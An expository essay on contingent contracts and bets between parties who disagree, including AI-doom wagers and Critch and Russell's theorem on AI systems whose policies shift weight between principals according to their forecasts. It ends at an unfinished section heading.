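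A cap suits a party that can bear small changes but fears a large one. The Program on Negotiation suggests that a town buying heating oil ask the vendor to limit annual price increases to 10%. The vendor then bears any increase beyond that, while the town still bears smaller changes.

A seller has reason to refuse to warrant a fact she can't check. Fasken reports that sellers gave no cybersecurity warranty in 22% of deals in the 2026 study, up from 5% the year before, and suggests that rapid advances in AI may have made them nervous.

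With a performance fee, the parties don't have to agree on what the work is worth. If a consultant expects to save a client $1 million and the client expects $200,000, then with a fee of 20% of the savings, she expects to earn $200,000 and the client expects to pay $40,000. The consultant usually bears none of the loss if the work does harm, so the client may want a penalty as well.

### When the loser cannot pay

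A promise is worth less if the outcome that triggers it also leaves the person who made it short of money. An earnout is fairly safe, because the buyer owes the money when the company has done well. A warranty is riskier, because the seller owes a refund after bad news and may have already spent the money. Buyers therefore often leave part of the price in escrow, an account that a third party holds until the claims are settled. Fasken gives the median escrow as 10% of the deal's value if the buyer has no insurance against false warranties and 0.5% if it does. A party that loses and lacks the cash can sometimes pay in another way. In a Program on Negotiation example, a teenager who can't cover her phone payments by babysitting makes up the difference by working in the family business.

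Stakes are harder to set for a catastrophe, because the winner may be dead or have no use for money. If so, the pessimist's marginal utility of money in the sharing rule is zero, and a payment after a catastrophe is worth nothing to the pessimist, however likely it thinks a catastrophe is.

The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who fears that AI will wipe out humanity, got around this by having the doubter pay first. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before January 1, 2030. For the bet, the world has not ended if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". If Caplan dies first, his heirs collect, and if the inflation index becomes unusable, the two men will agree on another or ask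 a third party.

The economist Scott Sumner reasonably asked in a comment how this differed from a loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. If he would otherwise have saved the money until 2030 at a lower rate, the bet pays him more whenever he can collect, whatever he thinks the chance of doom is. Yudkowsky would do better with a cheaper loan, which he also wouldn't have to repay if the world ended.

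Expecting doom makes future money worth less to a person, as impatience does. Someone who gives humanity a 50% chance of surviving until 2030 should value a dollar in 2030 at about half a dollar now, and may want to borrow at rates that other people would refuse. But accepting such a loan shows little about a person's beliefs unless we know what other loans they could get. The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet shows even less, because Yudkowsky said he made it because he had lost two large bets in 2016, had noticed that Caplan always won his, and wanted Caplan's winning streak on the side of human survival.

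With larger sums, the debtor's credit becomes the main issue. The forum post *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* describes a 2024 bet in which the author gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, he owes €20,000, adjusted for inflation, which amounts to interest of about 21% a year. A commenter objected that he could borrow more cheaply. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him without a stable income, that he wanted to show publicly how serious he was, and that the money would do far more good in 2024 than in 2028. He put his chance of never having to repay at about half, so he expected roughly to break even financially.

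The author calculated that the bet was worthwhile if he expected to receive at least 60% of what he was owed, since the bet would double his money and shares might have grown by 20% over the same period. He relied on what he knew of Colbourn's character. Colbourn had looked for stronger security for similar bets, but someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a contract secured on his house would probably be unenforceable.

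A pessimist who receives €10,000 and locks up €20,000 in cash to guarantee repayment has €10,000 less to spend before the catastrophe than if he had never made the bet, which defeats its purpose. A post on Econlib (2012) identified the pessimist's "own trustworthiness" as the real obstacle, and suggested that people could promise repayment up to the value of their net worth. The best security is something the pessimist can't spend before the catastrophe anyway, such as later earnings or a house he will go on living in.

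Few people have taken up these offers. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports that nobody else wanted the 2017 terms until 2026, when Caplan paid a second pessimist $250 for a promise of $500, adjusted for inflation, in 2030. This is a better deal for Caplan than the original bet, since his money doubles in under four years. He argues that people who expect doom should be borrowing heavily, and that they don't because they don't take their own view seriously. But they may have trouble finding lenders, care more about preventing the catastrophe than about enjoying the time before it, or be unsure enough about doom to worry about the debt.

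Any agreement with a party that forecasts catastrophe has to benefit that party before the catastrophe could happen. If an AI company offers a safety group a large compensation fund, payable after a disaster, the group gains almost nothing by its own forecast. The company could instead accept restrictions now, in return for the group's promise to support lifting them if certain warning signs haven't appeared by an agreed date. Like Caplan, the company would fulfill its side first. The group would later owe its consent, which it can't spend beforehand as it could money, although it could still refuse to give it.

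The parties could also bet on an earlier event, such as a serious accident that the pessimist expects to precede the catastrophe, so that the winner can still use what it wins. This would not work for a pessimist who expects the catastrophe to come without warning.

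## Writing the bargain into an AI system's policy

A contract usually names one event and one payment. An AI system that works for two principals over several months can settle a small bet between them after each observation, giving the winner more influence over its later decisions.

The economist John Harsanyi answered that simpler question. By his theorem, if the principals share the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes the expected value of

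w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are the principals' utilities and the weights w₁ and w₂ never change. Suppose the two research groups that share a laboratory give their scheduling system weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The system should then give the next hour on an instrument to group 1 whenever the hour is worth more than two-thirds as much to group 1 as to group 2. New results can change the system's estimate of what an hour is worth to each group, but they never change the two-thirds.

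*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that AI researchers often appeal to this theorem when they argue that a system should aggregate people's preferences. A footnote adds that the theorem requires common beliefs.

### The cake example

Critch and Russell use a cake to show why that requirement matters. Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon receive a cake and must either split it equally between them or give all of it to one of them. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half a cake and 30 from a whole one. Neither cares what color the cake is, but Alice thinks it has a 90% chance of being red and a 10% chance of being green, while Bob's probabilities are the reverse.

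| Robot's policy | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Always halve the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Always give it to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| Red cake to Alice, green cake to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| Green cake to Alice, red cake to Bob | 3 | 3 |

Alice is 90% sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure it is green. If the policy gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Both prefer this to halving the cake. Whatever the color, one of them will get 30 and the other nothing, so whether they should make the bet is a separate question.

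The bet can also make a deal possible, as the contingent price did for the drug company. If Alice and Bob could each get a utility of 22 by buying a separate robot, both would reject an even split but accept the color-dependent policy.

A robot with fixed weights can't follow this policy. Let r be the weight on Alice's utility and 1 − r the weight on Bob's. Once the robot has seen the cake, giving it all to Alice scores 30r, halving it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r). None of these scores depends on the cake's color, so the robot always gives Bob the whole cake if r is below one-third, and always divides it equally if r is between one-third and two-thirds.

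Color could affect the robot's choice only by breaking a tie between two equally good actions. At r = 1/3, halving ties with giving Bob everything, so Alice never gets more than half and expects at most 20. At r = 2/3, Bob likewise never gets more than half and expects at most 20. So no fixed weights give both of them an expected 27.

The robot can follow the policy by multiplying each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave to the color that appeared. With equal starting weights and a red cake, giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it in half scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 0.1 × 30 = 3.

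A smaller disagreement might not change what the robot does. If Alice gave red a 60% chance and Bob gave it 40%, the scores after a red cake would be 18 for giving it all to Alice, 20 for halving it and 12 for giving it all to Bob, so the robot would halve it. The bet is worth making only if each owner is more than two-thirds sure of a different color, because half a cake is worth two-thirds as much to them as a whole one.

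### The theorem and its proof

Critch and Russell's theorem applies the same correction to a system that acts and observes many times. At each step, a Pareto-optimal policy chooses the action that maximizes

w₁ · P₁(observations so far | actions so far) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(observations so far | actions so far) · E₂[U₂]

P₁ is the probability that Alice's prior gave to everything the system has observed, taking the system's own actions as given. Predicting how the world responds therefore increases her weight, but predicting what the system will do does not. E₁[U₁] is the utility Alice expects, after updating on the same observations, if the system takes the action and then continues with the policy. P₂ and E₂[U₂] mean the same for Bob, and each further principal adds another term.

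The proof plots each policy as a point, with the utility Alice expects on one axis and the utility Bob expects on the other, each by their own beliefs. The system can also choose randomly between two policies at the start, which gives any point on the line segment between them, so the points form a convex shape. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the upper right edge of this shape, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives two fixed weights, and the policy maximizes w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] as judged at the start. Conversely, any policy that maximizes such a sum is Pareto-optimal if both weights are positive. If Bob's weight were zero, the system might throw away cake that Alice had no use for but Bob would have wanted.

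Carol is a hypothetical person whose situation depends on a coin flip she never sees. With probability w₁, the world works as Alice believes and Carol has Alice's utilities. With probability w₂, it works as Bob believes and she has Bob's. Carol's expected utility from any policy is the weighted sum above, so a policy that is Pareto-optimal for Alice and Bob is the best policy for Carol.

Carol's best policy is easier to describe, because a single person who plans well always takes the action with the highest expected utility given what she has seen so far. To find an action's expected utility, Carol multiplies the probability that she is in Alice's world by the utility she would expect there, does the same for Bob's world, and adds the two results.

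The last step uses Bayes' rule. Carol's current probability of being in Alice's world is proportional to her starting probability, w₁, times the chance of her observations in that world, P₁. Putting this and the matching expression for Bob into Carol's expected utility gives the theorem. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and cancel, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights.

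Each w stays constant, but a principal's actual weight at a given moment is the product of w and P, which changes as P changes. In Borch and Wilson's rule for sharing money, the probabilities p₁(s) and p₂(s) play the same role as P does here, so the theorem is close to that rule with an AI system's actions in place of payments.

If Bob's predictions have been poor, the theorem requires the system to give his interests less weight but still judge what would serve them by his own beliefs. The system does not work out which principal is right and then use that principal's forecasts for everyone. In Carol's story, this is because Bob's beliefs and utilities apply in the same imaginary world. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), the first version of the result, calls the coin a fiction that ties how the world works to what is worth wanting. Critch speculates that a person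 who reasoned this way might feel that evidence had answered a moral question.

Critch stresses that he derived the shift in weight rather than assuming it. If the principals reject it, they will miss a bet that both of them wanted to make.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem, like the sharing rule for money, doesn't determine the starting weights, so the first open problem Critch lists is finding weights that give each side more than its fallback. He had in mind two nations that might build rival AI systems if they couldn't agree on a shared one. *New paper*, a note from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch then worked, applies the idea to AI developers. They disagree widely about how hard it is to make AI safe, and a formal way to settle such differences might make cooperation more attractive than racing.

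Critch and Russell also assume that the system remembers its whole history, and that the principals agree on which actions and observations are possible, even if the principals disagree about everything that lies behind the observations. They further assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and the policy, and have no further control once the system starts. They describe continued control as a separate problem, since real principals usually stay around and may want to back out.

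Critch also suggests that information could be part of the bargain. If Bob has evidence that Alice hasn't seen, she might give up some of her starting weight in return for it. Critch leaves open how to organize such a trade.

The hardest assumption to meet may be that the system knows what the principals really believe. An anonymous reviewer for NIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference that published a later version of the work, thought the scheme removed the incentive to cheat, because a principal gains by supplying a model that predicts well. Critch had been less sure, and the logarithmic sharing rule shows that his doubt was justified. In the earlier example, party 1 gave an event an 80% chance and party 2 gave it 30%. If party 1 knows party 2's estimate, it does best by claiming to believe about 65%. This gets it better odds, and by its own beliefs its share is then worth as much as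 a guaranteed 59.3% of the total, up from 57.4%. For party 2, which reports honestly, the equivalent figure falls from 56.8% to 53.3%.

### How fast the weight moves

Suppose one principal thinks that an event has a 60% chance of happening each day, and the other thinks it has a 50% chance. They start with equal weights, and over 100 days the event happens 60 times. Each day it happens, the ratio of the first principal's weight to the second's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Each day it doesn't, the ratio is multiplied by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. After 100 days the ratio is

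1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 7.5

so the first principal has about 88% of the weight and the second about 12%. A difference of ten percentage points, which two colleagues might hardly notice in conversation, has given one of them most of the control in just over three months.

The speed depends heavily on how much the principals disagree. In each row below, one principal's prediction exactly matches how often the event happens, and the other principal always predicts 50%.

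| Accurate forecast | Weight ratio after 100 days | Days to reach 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 1.08 to 1 | about 2,900 |
| 55% | 1.65 to 1 | about 460 |
| 60% | 7.5 to 1 | about 114 |
| 70% | about 3,700 to 1 | 28 |
| 80% | over 200 million to 1 | 12 |

For small disagreements, doubling the gap makes the weight move about four times as fast.

Chance also affects the ratio. Replacing one day without the event with one day with it multiplies the ratio by 1.5. If the event had happened on 55 of the 100 days instead of 60, the two principals would have been almost level. Even if the true chance is 60%, the principal who gave that figure has about an 18% chance of being behind after 100 days.

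How far the weight moves depends on the number of observations, however long they take to arrive. A system that records 100 independent events of this kind in an hour would move the weight as far as the daily event does in 100 days.

Old bets also keep their full effect on the weights. Suppose the event happens 60% of the time for 1,000 days, and the true frequency then drops to 50%. The principal who has said 50% all along is now right, but will need almost another 1,000 days to get back to equal weight.

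### The same result in economics

Economists found this pattern in markets before Critch and Russell found it in AI policies. Beygelzimer and colleagues show it for bettors who follow the Kelly criterion. If two such bettors start with equal money and give an event chances of 60% and 50%, the market price settles at 55%. If the event happens, the first bettor's share of the money rises from 50% to 0.5 × 0.6/0.55 = 54.5%. If it doesn't, that share falls to 44.4%. The ratio of the first bettor's money to the second's is then 1.2 or 0.8, as in the AI system, and after the same 100 days it is 7.5 to 1. Only the bettors' shares of the money change, and neither bettor learns anything.

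Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, describe a similar economy, in which traders' wealth shares change just as a Bayesian's probabilities for competing theories would. If none of the traders is right, the one whose beliefs are closest to the truth ends up with all the wealth. The AI system can likewise give nearly all its weight to a principal who forecasts badly, provided the other principal forecasts worse.

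Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that traders who predict inaccurately eventually lose their wealth to those who predict accurately, if all traders discount the future equally and choose for themselves how much to save. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied every Pareto-optimal way of dividing consumption over time and found that only beliefs and patience determine who survives in the long run, whatever the traders' attitudes to risk. Because this result applies to Pareto-optimal divisions and not only to markets, it also suggests what will happen when an AI system uses a Pareto-optimal policy to divide resources for its principals. Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, found a counterexample to one of their theorems, which gave a sufficient condition for a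 trader to lose everything, but the simpler case of independent events doesn't depend on that theorem.

A trader with less accurate beliefs can make up for it by being more patient. In Blume and Easley's model, a trader's prospects depend on the logarithm of the discount factor minus a measure of how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. If the event in the 60% and 50% example came once a year, the better forecaster would lose the whole advantage by valuing next year, relative to this one, about 2% less than the other does. Two principals of a long-lived AI system should therefore check whether they discount the future differently, because a difference in discounting alone will shift influence toward the more patient one.

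Real markets may select accurate traders much more slowly than these examples suggest. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) models investors who disagree about the economy's average growth rate, and finds the process "excessively slow" with realistic numbers. This disagreement resembles the top row of the table above, because one year of growth reveals little about the average. An AI system may get far more evidence in a week than investors get about long-run growth in a decade.

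A principal also needs to avoid overconfidence. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares traders who update by Bayes' rule with traders who use a "no-regret" method, which assumes little about the world and aims to do almost as well as the best fixed strategy in hindsight. A Bayesian whose prior includes the true model drives the no-regret traders out of the market. But if the prior omits the true model, the Bayesian almost surely loses to them, however small the error. A principal who enters a shared AI system with a single exact theory therefore risks more than a principal who leaves some probability for alternatives.

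### The 2018 experiment

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell built a small agent that follows the theorem, using a modified version of FrozenLake, a standard test problem in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 20% chance of putting the agent on a neighboring square it hadn't chosen. The researchers computed the agent's policy in advance with a planning method that used 331 sample points, each a possible degree of confidence in the two principals' models.

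The agent first ran in a world where moves always succeeded. It set off towards goal 2. By the ninth frame it had made eight successful moves, and it turned towards goal 1. Each success multiplies the ratio of principal 1's weight to principal 2's by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so eight of them multiply it by about 6.

When the researchers put the same agent in a slippery world, its first move failed. Principal 1 had given that zero probability, so principal 1's weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. No later observation could have raised that weight again.

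Desai and colleagues also estimated how the losing principal would see its prospects along the way by running 100 simulations from each position on the two routes, in the world the loser believed in. Principal 2's estimate of its chances stayed high until the agent turned at frame 9, then dropped sharply. Principal 1 lost hope after the first failed move. A principal can thus feel secure for most of the bet and then lose nearly everything in a few steps, which is when it would be most tempted to withdraw.

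The experiment shows that the theorem can produce a working agent, but tests little else. The researchers included no baseline, such as an agent with fixed weights, so the results don't show how much the bet was worth to either principal. The conference's reviewers asked for more experiments and pointed out that the agent could see its exact position on the grid, although the theory covers systems that see only part of their situation. One reviewer added that the agent wasn't doing reinforcement learning, because it used models supplied in advance instead of learning from rewards. Another doubted that principals could describe their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work.

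There has been little direct work since. No one seems to have published a larger experiment with an agent of this kind, or tried one with people who actually disagree. Research on AI systems with several principals has mostly dealt with conflicting values. A survey, *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), describes methods that combine the utilities of different groups or treat the combination as a game between them. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) deals with differences in belief between one principal and an AI agent, and analyzes when she should value having the agent choose for her. It does not include a second principal with whom she could bet.

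### Contracts and policies compared

| | Contingent contract | AI system's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the bet | A written clause | Often implicit in how the system chooses actions |
| Number of bets | One or a few | Up to one for every observation |
| Stakes | Usually a sum with a known maximum | Influence over all later decisions |
| Who observes the outcome | A person or body the parties name | Usually the system itself |
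| Who carries out the result | The loser, who has to pay | The system, without the loser's help |
| Loser's recourse | Arbitration or a court | Whatever the principals built in |

Critch and Russell think that contracts between parties with different beliefs also tend to contain implicit bets, because the parties look for terms that suit them both. They suggest that drafters could make contracts more attractive by stating the bets openly. An AI system's principals need explicitly stated bets even more, since a policy is harder to read than a contract clause. The principals could test for hidden bets by giving the system two histories that differ only in something neither of them cares about, such as the color of the cake, and checking whether it acts differently.

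A homeowner who loses a single bet with a builder owes him 5% of the price and nothing more, but a principal who loses a long run of small bets can end up with 12% of the weight on every later question, including questions unrelated to the forecasts. The principals could limit this by setting a minimum weight for each of them, but they would give up some of the gain they both expect. For example, if neither Alice's nor Bob's weight could fall below 35%, the robot would halve the cake whatever its color, and each would expect 20 instead of 27.

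The parties to a contract can name an auditor or a regulator to decide what happened. An AI system usually acts on its own sensors and records, so a faulty reading, or input that one of the principals controls, may decide a bet. In the 2018 version of the cake example, for instance, Alice and Bob disagree about what tint the robot's sensors will report.

The system also carries out the result itself. A buyer who owes an earnout can refuse to pay, and the seller then has to sue. An AI system starts to favor the winner on its own, so the winner has no debt to collect, but the loser has no chance to object first. By the time principal 2 in the FrozenLake experiment saw its prospects collapse, the agent was already on its way to the other goal. If the principals want a right of appeal, they have to write it into the policy before the system starts, when neither expects to need it.

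## Deciding whether the bet should be made at all

A bet that both parties want can still leave them worse off together. When Alice and Bob's robot gives the whole cake to one of them depending on the cake's color, each expects a utility of 27. But their combined utility is only 30, and halving the cake would have given them 40. So before they adopt such a policy, they should ask why its terms depend on an event.

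Parties may want a contingent term even if they agree on every probability. The event may be evidence about what to do, as when an AI system orders more vaccine for a hospital because rising flu cases mean people need more. Or the payment may motivate effort, as the homeowner's bonus gives the builder a reason to hurry. But the color of the cake doesn't affect who would enjoy it more, and nobody can change it, so Alice and Bob would have no reason to bet on it if they agreed about the odds. The objection below applies only to pure bets like this one.

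A rule can be adopted for more than one reason. A schedule that gives more laboratory time to the group with better results helps to show where the instruments are most useful. It is also a bet, to the extent that each group supports it only because it expects to win.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Economists usually hold that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should choose it. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objected that this principle ignores people's reasons, so it applies equally whether they agree on a choice for the same reasons or for contradictory ones. He called the second case spurious unanimity. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

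Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to the death, although either could back down. Each gives a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing. A man with these utilities wants the duel only if he is more than five-sixths (about 83%) sure of winning, and both men are at least 85% sure. They disagree about which result would be good and about which is likely, and together these disagreements lead them to agree to fight. Whoever wins, their combined utility falls by 4. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society can't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that society should stop it.

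*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) retells a story about two economists, Joseph Stiglitz and Robert Wilson, who argued about what was inside a pillow. Stiglitz was 90% sure the filling was natural, and Wilson was 90% sure it was artificial. They bet $100, and because they could find out only by cutting the pillow open, they agreed that the winner would buy a new one for $50. Each expected to gain 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100 = $35, but together they were certain to lose the $50 spent on the new pillow.

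People who think adults should be free to make their own choices usually make an exception for choices that harm others. Brunnermeier and colleagues argue that the exception covers this bet, because Stiglitz's own forecast is that he gains $35 and Wilson loses $85, while Wilson's forecast is that Wilson gains $35 and Stiglitz loses $85. One of the three researchers disagrees with calling this an externality, a cost that one person's choice imposes on another. The doubt is reasonable, since Wilson accepted the bet and doesn't think it costs him anything.

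Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) argue in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* that a trade based on different beliefs deserves more suspicion than one based on different tastes, because conflicting forecasts can't both be right, whereas tastes can't be mistaken. Suppose one person would give up two bananas for an apple and another would give up two apples for a banana. If each has one apple and one banana, the first should trade a banana for the second's apple. Now replace the apple with a dollar payable if oil costs more than $100 a barrel in a year, and the banana with a dollar payable if it doesn't. If the first person gives the high price a probability of two-thirds and the second gives it one-third, the mathematics is identical and they make the same swap. Both are content after the fruit swap, but once the oil price is known, one has two dollars and the other has nothing.

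### The no-betting test

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler accept that people with different beliefs should often trade. They propose that a deal must meet two conditions to count as an improvement. First, everyone the deal affects must prefer it by their own beliefs. Second, the deal must pass the no-betting test, which requires some single belief under which they would all still prefer it, though nobody has to hold that belief.

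A founder gives her start-up a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. An investor who gives it a 30% chance puts in $1 million for half of the profit. His half would be $4.5 million if the company succeeds. He gains on average if the chance of success is above about 18%, and she gains if it is above zero. The deal is attractive because he takes a risk that she doesn't want, not because they disagree.

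The table applies the test to this deal and the others.

| Deal | Event | One party gains if the event's probability is | The other gains if it is | Shared beliefs that suit both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duel | First man wins | above 5/6 | below 1/6 | none |
| Pillow | Natural filling | above 2/3 | below 1/3 | none |
| Cake | Red cake | above 2/3 | below 1/3 | none |
| Start-up | Success | above 0 | above 2/11 | above 2/11 |
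| Company sale | Approval | below 1 | above 1/7 | between 1/7 and 1 |

Selling the drug company gets the seller 15 more than keeping it if the drug isn't approved, and the same amount if it is. The buyer ends up 30 ahead with approval and 5 behind without it, and so gains on average if approval is more than one-seventh likely. The cake policy fails because it requires red to be both more than two-thirds likely and less than one-third likely, which is impossible.

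A pure bet always fails if the parties' initial holdings don't depend on the event. They couldn't all expect to win if they shared the same beliefs, and people who don't enjoy risk would have no other reason to bet.

The test can be run without searching through possible beliefs. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler prove that a suitable shared belief exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the parties' utilities, the weighted total is higher with the deal in at least one outcome. With equal weights, the cake policy scores 15 for either color and halving scores 20, so the policy fails. This check uses the parties' utilities but not their beliefs, which is useful for a shared AI system because its principals can gain by misreporting what they believe. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) shows that the computation is easy once someone has listed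 the outcomes and utilities. For an AI system that will run for years, that list may be too long to write down.

### Bets that pass the test

The result of the test depends on what the parties would otherwise do. If the buyer of the drug company pays nothing at signing and 95 on approval, the deal still passes the test when the alternative is no sale, since both sides gain at any shared probability of approval above two-sevenths. But cutting the signing payment by another 5 and adding 10 on approval is a pure bet, which the seller wants only if approval is more than 50% likely and the buyer only if it is less. A worthwhile sale can therefore include a large bet that the test misses when applied only to the whole deal, so the parties should also apply it to each increase in the stakes.

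Almost any bet can also pass the no-betting test if the parties add an unlikely outcome that makes everyone rich, because the shared belief can give that outcome a high probability. Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, shows this with a version of the pillow bet. Both parties give a 10% chance to a third filling, goose down, which would let them resell the pillow for $150 and come out $30 ahead each. If the filling is feather or polyester, the winner gains $10 and the loser pays $100. The bet passes under a shared belief that goose down is 70% likely. Qu would require the shared belief to keep every probability on which the parties already agree. With goose down at 10%, they lose $75 between them on average, so the bet fails.

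Gayer and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which each party must think that the deal is good for the other side too. The company sale passes, because the buyer gains 23 by the seller's estimate of 80%, and the seller gains 10.5 by the buyer's estimate of 30%. Each thinks the other is getting the better bargain. In their example of a deal that fails, an entrepreneur agrees to work 16 hours a day for three years in return for half of the profits. Her investor gives the company a 30% chance of success and expects to do well himself, but he would tell his own daughter not to take the job. The deal still passes the no-betting test, because both would want it if they shared the entrepreneur's belief that the chance of success is 90%.

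Gayer and colleagues also show that two deals that each pass the no-betting test can fail it when combined, although a series of deals that only divide up existing wealth can't add up to a pure bet. The principals of an AI system should therefore test the whole policy instead of approving it one step at a time.

The test can also be too strict. Gilboa and Samuelson (2022), in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that people who can't give precise probabilities may have good reasons to trade even when no single shared probability would justify the trade. Their extended test also accepts trades that a shared uncertainty about the probabilities could justify.

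### The belief-neutral criterion

A deal that fails the no-betting test doesn't count as an improvement, but that doesn't make leaving the pillow alone better than the bet, because both men prefer the bet. Brunnermeier and colleagues wanted a criterion that could rank the bet below doing nothing, so they ignore what each man expects from the bet under his own forecast.

Their criterion covers every mixture of the parties' beliefs, which for the pillow means every probability of a natural filling from 10% to 90%. An arrangement is belief-neutral inefficient if, under each of these beliefs, some alternative would make at least one party better off and nobody worse off. The alternative can differ from one belief to the next. An arrangement is belief-neutral efficient if no such alternative exists under any of these beliefs.

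Under Stiglitz's belief, the bet transfers $80 from Wilson to him on average and destroys the pillow. If Wilson gave him $80 instead, both would be better off under that belief, because the pillow would survive. Under every other mixture of their beliefs, some direct payment would also leave both better off than the bet, so the bet is inefficient and leaving the pillow alone is efficient.

The cake policy is inefficient too. If red is 50% likely, Alice and Bob expect 15 each from it, and halving the cake gives them 20 each. If red is 90% likely, Alice expects 27 and Bob expects 3. If the robot instead ignored the color, halved the cake 30% of the time and otherwise gave it all to Alice, she would still expect 27 and Bob would expect 6.

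In some disputes, the criterion can't rank the options. Suppose Wilson is 90% sure that the pillow contains poison, and suppose removing a poisonous pillow from circulation is worth $100. Opening it gains the two of them $85 on average by Wilson's belief and loses them $35 by Stiglitz's. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise a planner to leave people alone in such cases. Here, opening the pillow provides evidence that matters, in addition to settling the bet.

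The criterion applies only when a planner is sure that some beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence. Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest looking for such distortions by ruling out other reasons to trade. For instance, people who buy a lot of stock in their own employer add to their risk and tend to lose money, so neither insurance nor inside knowledge explains the purchases. Two principals whose priors differ because of culture and upbringing may not have distorted beliefs, in which case there is less reason to overrule them.

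### The case for letting people bet

The simplest defense of betting is that the parties consented. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler consider the view that people should be sovereign over their beliefs as they are over their tastes. In one interpretation of decision theory, probabilities and utilities only summarize someone's choices mathematically, so a trade based on different beliefs is no different from a trade based on different tastes in fruit. They reply that people treat beliefs and tastes differently in practice. We ask experts how likely something is, and we change our minds when we learn more, but we don't ask them whether we like bananas.

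They add that consent carries much less weight when an institution bets with other people's money. A pension fund could hardly defend earning half the market's return by saying that it had adopted more optimistic beliefs than the market's. The same problem arises when a government or company is the principal of an AI system, because the people who would bear the loss didn't choose the forecast.

Betting also rewards accurate forecasting. In ordinary markets, traders who pay for information reveal some of it through their trades, so others get it for free and too few people collect it. Brunnermeier and colleagues point out that people who expect to profit from their disagreements have an extra reason to collect information, and that a fair assessment should weigh this benefit against the harm of speculation.

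When Filan cited the stock market as an institution that works even though its traders hold different beliefs, Critch agreed that it encourages better prediction but worried that it concentrates resources in the people and institutions that predict best. Filan replied that someone who knows little about companies can buy the whole market and still do well. A principal of a bet-settling AI system can protect itself in a similar way by adopting the other side's forecasts, because the weights don't change when both sides make the same predictions. But it has to realize at the start that it is the worse forecaster.

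The strongest argument for making the bet is that some good agreements would otherwise fail. Critch studies Pareto-optimal policies because negotiators can't be sure how attractive the other side's fallback is. A plan that leaves gains unused may be worse for one side than its fallback, when a better plan would not have been. He fears that a failure to share powerful AI systems could lead to conflict.

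A bet can also produce an agreement that the parties would be better off without. If Alice and Bob could each get a utility of 22 from a separate robot, they would have 44 between them, while a shared robot can give them at most 40. They would both choose the shared robot only because each expects to win the cake, and if they held the same beliefs, at least one of them would refuse. The drug company sale, by contrast, creates value with or without approval, so the bet in its price helps the parties make a worthwhile deal. Sharing a robot could still be worthwhile if separate robots might lead to a fight that neither owner has taken into account.

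### Critch's own position

Critch doesn't recommend the policy in his theorem. He told Filan that he uses the theorem to describe what a Pareto-optimal policy must do when beliefs differ, and that he thinks following such a policy would have many bad consequences. He called the theorem "simultaneously a negative result".

Critch gave the example of the software recording his interview with Filan. Suppose he knew little about the company behind it and assumed it respected privacy, while Filan knew it didn't. Critch would agree to the interview and later discover that the company had misused the recording. His mistaken belief would have made the cooperation possible, and he would have suffered the consequences. The same thing could happen at every step with an AI system.

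Critch describes the choice as a trade-off between cooperation and fairness. A policy that settles bets gives people with different beliefs more reasons to join, but it is unfair to those who joined because of a misconception. When Filan asked how the work could do harm, Critch imagined people signing up to a system built on his formula, each excited because of their own beliefs, with some of them "getting really screwed over". He said he could imagine a future in which people have a right to informed trade, as they now have a right to education. He doesn't claim to know the right balance between fairness and cooperation.

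### Why no system can respect every shared preference

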